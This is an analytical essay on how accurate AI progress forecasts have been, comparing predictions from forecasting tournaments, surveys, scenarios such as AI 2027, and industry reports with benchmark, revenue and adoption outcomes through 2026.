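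The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022, after Minerva's release, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that accuracy reached 69.6% on MATH, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, the 66th percentile. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well enough on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range, even though they had an extra month and could read his published forecast. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

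That error looks much more like inattention than disbelief. Some people also had information that the forecasters couldn't get. One contest participant skipped the MMLU question because he had seen GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

A reader of *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* wrote that a prediction of 93% on MMLU for 2025 "FEELS high", but then calculated how much the gap to a perfect score had shrunk as developers used more computing power for training. Someone could check that calculation for errors, which is an advantage over relying on the feeling.

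Two benchmarks over two years are a narrow basis for any general conclusion. In the discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one contributor said he considered MATH and MMLU more informative than a typical Metaculus question about AI, but not informative enough to strongly outweigh the earlier analysis, which had leaned towards finding overestimates of progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

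From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in past tournaments) and 89 experts on the risks covered. They answered forecasting questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, listed questions about outcomes less than 3 years, 10 years and more than 30 years ahead.

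The participants went through four stages and explained their forecasts to one another in teams. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid people for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes these payments as an experiment to find early signs of who is reliable about the distant future.

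By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of the AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The domain experts are specialists in each question's field.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
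| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures make sense as the probability of progress at least as fast as what happened, since a forecaster is unlikely to give 20% to one exact score. On that reading, a low probability here corresponds to a high percentile in Prieto's analysis. A calibrated group's probabilities would average about 50%, with about as many above as below. All eight are below 50%, so both groups underestimated progress on every one of these questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

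Steinhardt had anticipated this in 2023, when he compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. He ranked Metaculus first, the AI experts second and the superforecasters third. The superforecasters initially made a particularly bad forecast for MATH, giving only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had reached 50% around the time they submitted it, but they had apparently missed the news. The experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva's result.

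Participants also seem to have expected slow growth in spending on AI training. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with a model by Epoch AI. The superforecasters' figures imply that spending on the largest training runs grows by 6.4 to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91%. Over eight years, spending would grow 2.3-fold at 11% a year and 10-fold at 34%. Epoch AI's range is itself a projection, so the comparison shows only that the two disagree. But forecasting spending doesn't require imagining anything that sounds like science fiction.

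There are several reasons for caution about the experts' better record. Few AI specialists answered some of the questions. For example, only nine gave a date for the arrival of advanced AI, and one or two people can move the median of such a small group. The specialists also weren't a random sample of their field. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about advanced AI. A reader of FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who already expected AI to advance fast may have been more likely to join and to stay.

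Luck could also explain more than the table suggests. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give all of them 20.1% or less only about once in 600 tries:

$$0.201^4 \approx 0.0016$$

But the same advance in language models drove all four results. A model that reasons better gets higher scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and is a better starting point for olympiad problems, so the four results may amount to a single surprise. If they were perfectly dependent, the chance of all four would be 20.1%. For the domain experts, the same calculation gives about 4% with independence and 43.5% with perfect dependence. The true chance is somewhere in between.

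### Carbon capture and green hydrogen

FRI's participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Their median forecasts for 2024 were far too high for both green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
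|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide removed by direct air capture, tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters were too pessimistic about language models, but they expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. The experts expected 60 times as much. So the simplest explanation for the superforecasters' errors on AI, that they are pessimistic about technology in general, is wrong.

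The comparison is also weak evidence against the idea that people discount forecasts that sound like science fiction. Machines that remove carbon from the air sound at least as much like science fiction as a program that scores well on multiple-choice exams, so people who discounted forecasts for that reason should have underestimated carbon capture. The evidence is weak because nobody rated how strange the questions sounded. Many countries had also adopted climate targets that depend on such machines, so by 2022 the idea may no longer have seemed strange to people who followed the subject.

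Domain experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI and climate specialists were different people, but both groups may tend to expect a lot from their own field, as Armstrong found among researchers working on general AI. If so, the AI specialists' advantage in this tournament came partly from working in a field that happened to do well.

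All this rests on two climate questions and four AI questions, which FRI singled out from the 38 because their results were surprising. The results fit what Prieto found on Metaculus, where the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated hardware progress. In the 2016 survey of researchers, the milestones reached earlier than forecast were also mostly in language and code, while folding laundry took longer than forecast. Most of these results would be explained by a tendency to underestimate software and overestimate things that have to be physically built, or by a few unusually good years for language models. We can't yet distinguish the two explanations using the tournaments.

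### How well simple rules did

FRI compared its participants with two mechanical rules: trend extrapolation and the no-change forecast, which assumes that the present value won't change. The typical participant beat neither rule over the 38 questions. Participants still did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was around the 3rd percentile of the participants. Superforecasters and domain experts had almost the same overall accuracy.

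The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

Forecasters in other fields have had the same difficulty. During the first two waves of COVID-19 in the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected several teams' forecasts of deaths. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) found that no team beat a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead. Some teams beat it three or four weeks ahead, mostly during the first wave, and an equal-weighted average of all the teams was among the best forecasts. Over a short period, most things continue much as before, and forecasters who add their own judgement also add some error.

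The rules' success doesn't show that they work well for AI. Many of FRI's questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, such as attacks with unconventional weapons. A no-change forecast is nearly perfect on such questions. On AI benchmarks, it falls short whenever someone sets a new record, which usually happened in these years.

Trend extrapolation is also difficult on new benchmarks such as MATH. In August 2021, MATH had hardly any trend to extrapolate. By June 2022, the best score had risen 43.4 points in a little under a year, and someone who added the same gain again would have forecast 93.7% for June 2023.

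| Forecast for MATH in June 2023, made in mid-2022 | Value | Error against the outcome of 69.6% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 19.3 points too low |
| Continue the last year's gain | 93.7% | 24.1 points too high |

The trend was the less accurate of the two rules here. Steinhardt's judgement was more accurate than both, and the outcome fell near the middle of his range. Two scores a year apart are too few to establish a rate, and growth in a score that can't exceed 100% has to slow eventually.

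### Accuracy and long-run risk

People who expect AI to advance quickly often cite results like these as a reason to trust their views on its dangers. The participants had also estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, so FRI could test whether accurate forecasters hold particular views about risk. The median superforecaster gave human extinction from any cause a 1% chance, and the median domain expert gave it 6%. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI.

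Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with these estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't distinctly more worried or more relaxed than the least accurate quarter. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Participants who later commented on the announcement gave practical reasons. They had argued in slow written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, some had waited more than a week for a reply, and many people had stopped taking part.

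Another reason may be that the participants mostly agreed about the near future. According to a passage quoted in the same discussion, those most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. They disagreed about how very capable machines would affect the world, which MATH scores could not resolve.

The long-run numbers may also depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. FRI had not tested this on the tournament's participants. An FRI employee, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect among them because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

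Much of what we can learn about AI from the tournament depends on the questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the only five domain experts who answered gave it 9%. On the log score, where lower is better, the superforecasters would score 4.61 and the experts 2.41 if the answer is yes, and 0.01 and 0.09 if it is no. A yes would therefore separate the two groups much more than a no, but it would still be a single question decided by one person's opinion.

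## Since 2016: Bold predictions and detailed scenarios

If the tournament forecasters guessed too low because faster progress seemed absurd, people who are comfortable with strange futures should have done better. Since 2016, several such people have published AI forecasts with specific dates. Some forecasts were remarkably accurate, and others predicted machines that came years late or still don't exist. People remember both kinds because of how they turned out, so we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often bold forecasts are right.

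### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year scenario for AI. He says he wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on to 2026. A scenario this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to grade each detail separately.

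*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions about 2022 to 2024. A reader did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition. For the essay's last two years, we have only Collier's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo himself, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
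| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Hype about AI grew, as he forecast |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Revenue was high enough to recoup training costs, as he forecast |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | The largest training run was about the size he forecast, but the chip shortage did not ease |
| 2025 | no count | no count | no count | Agents that browse the web and use a computer arrived, but developers did not train them on games as he expected |
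| 2026 | no count | no count | no count | AI assistants became common, but people did not split into separate political internets |

That makes 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The passage about 2025 may be the most impressive. Kokotajlo wrote that making models bigger would be out of fashion. Instead, developers would let models run for longer before answering and organise them into "bureaucracies", in which one agent calls on another and a third reviews the work. Developers now sell systems of both kinds. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was from the technology of the time, and had been lucky with the exact years.

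Kokotajlo was wrong mostly about society and factories. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would lead liberals and conservatives to use separate technology, and he expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. He also predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, two years later than it did. Some grades depend on the judge. He forecast that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but never defined "substantially". The reader counted this forecast among the best in the essay, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models.

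The errors about AI itself, by contrast, tend to be underestimates. The reader thought Kokotajlo's essay was too pessimistic about what the technology could do, and Kokotajlo thinks he slightly underestimated how many people would use it. He wrote that hundreds of millions would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and now puts the number in the billions. By his own account, he also predicted no self-driving cars, though passengers in several American cities can hail one. So even a forecaster who was willing to sound wild made some predictions that were too low.

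Thane (2025), a LessWrong user, asked Kokotajlo how speculative the essay had seemed to him when he wrote it. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found it about right, and that it seemed much less wild to insiders than to everyone else. Thane, who barely knew how the technology worked in 2021, said he could not have come close to predicting any of it. Kokotajlo's advantage over most readers may therefore have been his knowledge of the field rather than an ability to resist a feeling of absurdity. The two are hard to separate, because knowing how a machine works also makes it seem less strange.

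It's also only one essay, and people chose to grade it because it looked right. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who criticised him in hindsight to produce an equally detailed story written in 2021 that had done better. That is a reasonable reply to a critic, but it doesn't remove the selection bias. He wrote the essay for a workshop on such stories, and a fair test would grade everything the participants wrote.

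### How the authors of "AI 2027" graded it

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors used the same method for *AI 2027*, whose time horizon curve appeared earlier. In this scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people. The Croatian newspaper Večernji list reported in *Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva* that Gary Marcus called the scenario's conclusions science-fiction nonsense.

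The team published its first grades in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. This doesn't mean that 65% of the predictions came true. For each quantity, the graders compare how far along the scenario the world has got with how much time has passed. If the scenario starts at date $t_0$, and today's value at date $T$ is the one the scenario reaches at date $s$, the pace is in effect

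$$\text{pace} = \frac{s - t_0}{T - t_0}$$

For example, the leading company in the scenario reached a market valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months, so its pace was 2/6, or about a third of the scenario's. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion when the scenario had $18 billion, a pace slightly above 1. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software, the authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

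The headline figure depends on how the graders combine these numbers. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each subject first and got 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on which forecast curve it is compared with. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' forecasting model, which is about on schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

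The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research scored worst, and much of the error came from overestimating the starting point. *AI 2027* was written before METR published its trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, so its estimate for early 2025 was too high. By the end of the year, the speed-up had only reached that estimate. In a reply to critics on Second Thoughts, the team said the low grade mostly reflected their revised view of the starting point, not slow improvement.

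A note from July 2026 raised the overall figure to "more like 75%", and an August update gave a range of 70 to 90%. Progress did speed up in 2026, but the team had also dropped expired predictions from the August calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of the worst misses. Some of the wider story was clearly wrong by then. In the scenario, China's government had merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of that.

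The authors graded themselves and chose the quantities, weights and curves. But they published their spreadsheet and led with 65% rather than the more favorable 84%, so they were probably not trying to flatter themselves. Outside checks in the first six months disagreed with each other. In July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) judged AI agents to be behind. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* put the world about one month behind the scenario after six months, or at about 83% of the scenario's pace.

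*AI 2027* moderately overestimated progress according to all these grades, which cover only the scenario's ordinary years. Kokotajlo told Thane that the scenario continues familiar trends for about two years and then tries to describe an "intelligence explosion", which is much harder to predict. A pace of 75% up to August 2026 is weak evidence about whether that explosion will happen.

The authors' personal forecasts were later than the scenario from the beginning, and moved even later during 2025. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August, the dates had moved slightly earlier.

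### Radiologists, driverless cars and code

AI researchers have continued to make bold predictions like those of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

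Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his prediction that AI would soon read scans better than they do. Programs can match specialists at finding particular diseases in test sets of images, but a radiologist also handles unusual cases, talks to other doctors and takes legal responsibility for the result. A hospital that had followed the advice would have been short of staff within a few years, even if the prediction had been nearly right.

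Driverless cars arrived later than some predicted. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, was more sceptical, and forecast in 2019 that no company would drive more than 15 million autonomous miles that year. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the totals as 1.45 million for Waymo, Google's sister company, 831,000 for Cruise and 108,000 for Baidu. But it would also have been wrong to conclude in 2020 that the technology would never work. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix that year, and by late 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities, while Cruise had closed its robotaxi business.

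The forecast about code missed by much less. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, judges that the forecast had not come true by the first deadline, in September 2025, though it calls the situation somewhat complicated.

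In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But in *When AI builds itself*, published that June, Anthropic put Claude's share of the code it merged in May at over 80%. Taken at face value, that could still be below 90%, eight months after the deadline, at a company with every reason to use the tool. The share across the whole industry was presumably lower. Still, anyone who dismissed Amodei's forecast as ridiculous in March 2025 was further off than he was, at least about Anthropic.

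The share of code written by AI is also a weaker measure of progress than it seems. Redwood points out that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40% in autumn 2025, when Claude was probably already writing most of their code. Programmers also decide what to build, check the results and wait for experiments to finish.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made a far bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Amodei had already said that a company would be able to run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

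Redwood made this forecast testable. It took powerful AI to mean AI that could do AI research with virtually no human help, nearly all the remote scientific work of most individual laboratories, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast fails if AI systems are obviously incapable of any of these at the start of July 2027. In late 2025 Redwood put the chance that the forecast would come true at about 6%. Anthropic had given no probability, so Redwood assumed it meant roughly 50%.

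Redwood also worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right, by shortening the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its original length.

| Date | Tasks that AI would complete more often than not inside an AI company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | a day of an engineer's work | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | many months | about 5 times |
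| December 2026 | virtually all research engineering | not needed as a measure, since AI does the work |

To compare this with METR's measurements, Redwood suggested halving the 50% time horizon, because real tasks inside a company are harder than test tasks. That reduces Claude Mythos Preview's horizon from at least 16 hours to at least 8, about one working day. So by this measure, the fast timeline was still plausible in the spring of 2026. By the autumn it looked much less likely. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 46% of the company's internal research tasks that take two to four hours, when the timeline required success on tasks that take many months.

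The sceptical side also erred, by underestimating progress in 2026. Redwood's main argument was that METR's trend pointed to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both by May. In a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author now expected progress in 2026 to be a decent amount faster than in 2025, having previously expected it to be a bit slower. Redwood may well still turn out to be right about powerful AI.

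By December 2026 parts of Anthropic's description had become hard to dismiss. It had included proving unsolved theorems, and in late November the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Zvi, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This is a second-hand report of an extraordinary result. The description had also included writing extremely good novels, but the same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. A week earlier, in *AI #195*, Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and might not, so he evidently didn't think they had arrived yet.

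Redwood's deadline is seven months away, so the forecast could still come true. If it doesn't, the log score penalty is 0.69 for a 50% forecast and 0.06 for a 6% forecast. If it does, the penalty for Redwood's 6% is 2.81. Musk's deadline is even sooner. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists his forecast of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026 as the most aggressive public claim of its kind.

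### Sixty-nine forecasts that nobody picked afterwards

The State of AI Report is a better sample because it makes about ten forecasts every year and grades all of them the next year. Nathan Benaich, whose firm Air Street Capital invests in AI companies, publishes the report, and its authors grade the forecasts themselves. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

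Some of the grades look generous. In 2021 the authors forecast that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of the time with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They graded this forecast as correct based on a model with about a fifth of the parameters that scored 89.53% when the record was 90.88%. But many of the forecasts were for specific, unlikely events, so 48% is a better result than it would be for predicting coin tosses.

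Sorted by direction, almost all the misses were too fast.

| What went wrong | Misses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The technology, or people's use of it, moved more slowly than forecast | 10 | a drug discovered by machine learning succeeding in trials by 2019; self-improving agents in 2024; over 5% of a big retailer's online sales through AI agents in 2026 |
| A deal, an investment or a government action did not come within the year | 12 | a takeover of one of five AI chip start-ups by a large company in 2022; over $1 billion spent on training one model in 2024 |
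| Something kept growing that the authors expected to fade | 1 | investment in humanoid robots, which rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025 |

Much of this apparently strong evidence that bold forecasters overestimate AI comes from the form of the forecasts. Nearly all of them say that some event will happen within a year. If it doesn't happen, the forecast was too fast. If it happens on a far larger scale than anyone expected, the forecast just counts as a hit, so the final score doesn't show an underestimate, even by a factor of ten or more. In 2022 the forecasters predicted that a big technology company would invest more than $1 billion in a company building general AI, and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. They also predicted over $100 million for organisations working on AI safety, and counted Anthropic, which raised up to $4 billion, as a hit.

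Six of the forecasts were that something would stay as it was or fade. Four were hits, including the one about driverless cars. One was a partial hit, and the one about humanoid robots was a miss. Six forecasts are too few to prove that caution works better, and it is easy to be right when predicting that something won't happen.

The authors say their misses were mostly about timing. In 2018 they expected access to Asian chip makers to become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year, but it took until 2022. This fits the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists are better at judging what is feasible than when it will happen. They also did better on what technology companies would build than on money and politics. On their forecasts up to 2024, they scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but 38% each on investment and geopolitics.

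Their forecasts for 2026 scored 45%, the worst result since the first year, even though AI improved very quickly in those twelve months. All three misses were about how shoppers, viewers or governments would respond to AI.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for results like these in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the speed at which people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production around them. Narayanan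 and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve fast.

Someone can hold this view without finding fast progress absurd, and could accept every point on METR's chart. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a similar point in the Večernji list article, saying that people increasingly recognise how much inertia in society slows radical change.

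Radiology fits the argument well, because the profession kept growing after image-reading programs came into use. Shopping agents fit too. Observer reports that OpenAI's Instant Checkout gave underwhelming results when Walmart tried it, and that OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users to their web browsers with built-in agents. Walmart had more success with a chatbot inside its own app, which customers already used.

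Driverless cars only partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. For most of the delay, the companies did not have a car that was safe enough without a driver, so capability was holding them back. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that demonstrations don't show whether a car is reliable in the real world. That is true, but it makes their argument harder to test, because one can then describe almost any delay in capability as a delay in use.

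Programming is evidence against the claim that AI spreads slowly. Anthropic handed most of its code-writing to Claude in little more than a year. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*, a very bold scenario, though benchmark scores fell short of it. AI is easier to adopt in software than in many other fields because programmers can test the output immediately, no regulator has to approve it, and the companies that make the models are also their keenest customers. Chatbots also spread quickly, because anyone with a phone could try one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change, since many people use these tools for only a small part of their working time.

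The time between a working system and its wide use has been about a year for code at one AI company, and more than a decade for large parts of medicine. A forecaster who predicts exactly when AI will be able to do a task can still be wrong by that many years about when it will affect jobs.

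## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 against what happened

A forecaster can predict AI test scores correctly and still misjudge revenue, because businesses adopt AI more slowly than laboratories improve it. A survey that closed in January 2025 asked respondents to forecast both. Several other forecasters made numerical forecasts for the end of 2025 or 2026, and most of the 2025 questions now have answers.

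### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled. The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast five benchmark scores, four risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

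Epoch AI analysed the results after the year ended. AI Digest had recruited most respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People with these views are unlikely to reject a forecast because it sounds like science fiction. If they also underestimated progress, the cause was probably something else.

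| Question | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
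| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | under 0.5% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group forecast the benchmarks well. Four of its five median forecasts were too low, but two of those were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast was far off. The small differences mean little because the outcomes are rough. The RE-Bench result comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven problems, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

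The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. On 20 December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual outcome, and o3 had already beaten that forecast before 2025 began. Among those who answered afterwards, the median was about 10 points too high. The combined figure of 40% was nearly perfect because it mixed the two groups, and a different mix would have produced an underestimate or an overestimate.

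AI Digest gave respondents an outdated starting point for Cybench. It told them the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the outdated starting point could account for about half of the 20-point miss.

Some respondents also gave a range they considered 80% likely to contain the answer. For SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 87% of those ranges contained it, so people were slightly underconfident. The figure was 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue.

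### The flawed revenue baseline

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024 combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI, about $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, but the OpenAI figure dated from August. Epoch AI later put OpenAI at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion in December, or $6.4 billion together.

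The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure that respondents saw. If they had applied the same multiple to the correct one, they would have said

$$\$6.4 \text{ billion} \times \frac{16}{4.7} \approx \$21.8 \text{ billion}$$

That closes about 40% of the gap and leaves a shortfall of more than $8 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

A forecast that three companies will sell $30 billion worth of AI a year sounds like a business plan, and it requires no kind of intelligent machine that did not already exist in 2024. Yet people who took human extinction seriously underestimated these sales by nearly half, while they were close on most of the benchmarks. They also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was, so they did not guess low on everything besides benchmarks.

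Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were mixed. OpenAI rated its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median was 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI's write-up counts that rating as having risen too. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The average log score on the three resolved questions, where lower is better, is 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 for answering 50% to each. But in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to void the weapons question because OpenAI had rewritten its framework. Without that question the average is 0.47, clearly better than answering 50%.

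### Short and long timelines scored alike

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others (higher is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the group got the benchmarks about right and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on course for HLMI by then. But people with later dates predicted the same scores at least as well, which undercuts that inference. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still put HLMI decades away if they think the benchmarks leave out most of what such a machine would need to do.

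Staff of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also took part. Daniel Kokotajlo came eighth of the 138 people who answered before o3, and two colleagues were in the top 16 of 413 overall. They did especially well on Cybench and on public concern. Kokotajlo and one of the colleagues did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. So these forecasters, who are comfortable with strange futures, did well here, though their forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others.

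### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who later joined METR, came third. She had registered her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. When she graded them in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was too low. She noted that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI is.

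She had also misread the revenue question as asking for the whole year's total. She doubts this mattered, because she had multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth rate, which gives the same answer under either reading.

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes. She gave a 20% chance to anything below 15 hours and a 20% chance to anything above roughly 40 hours.

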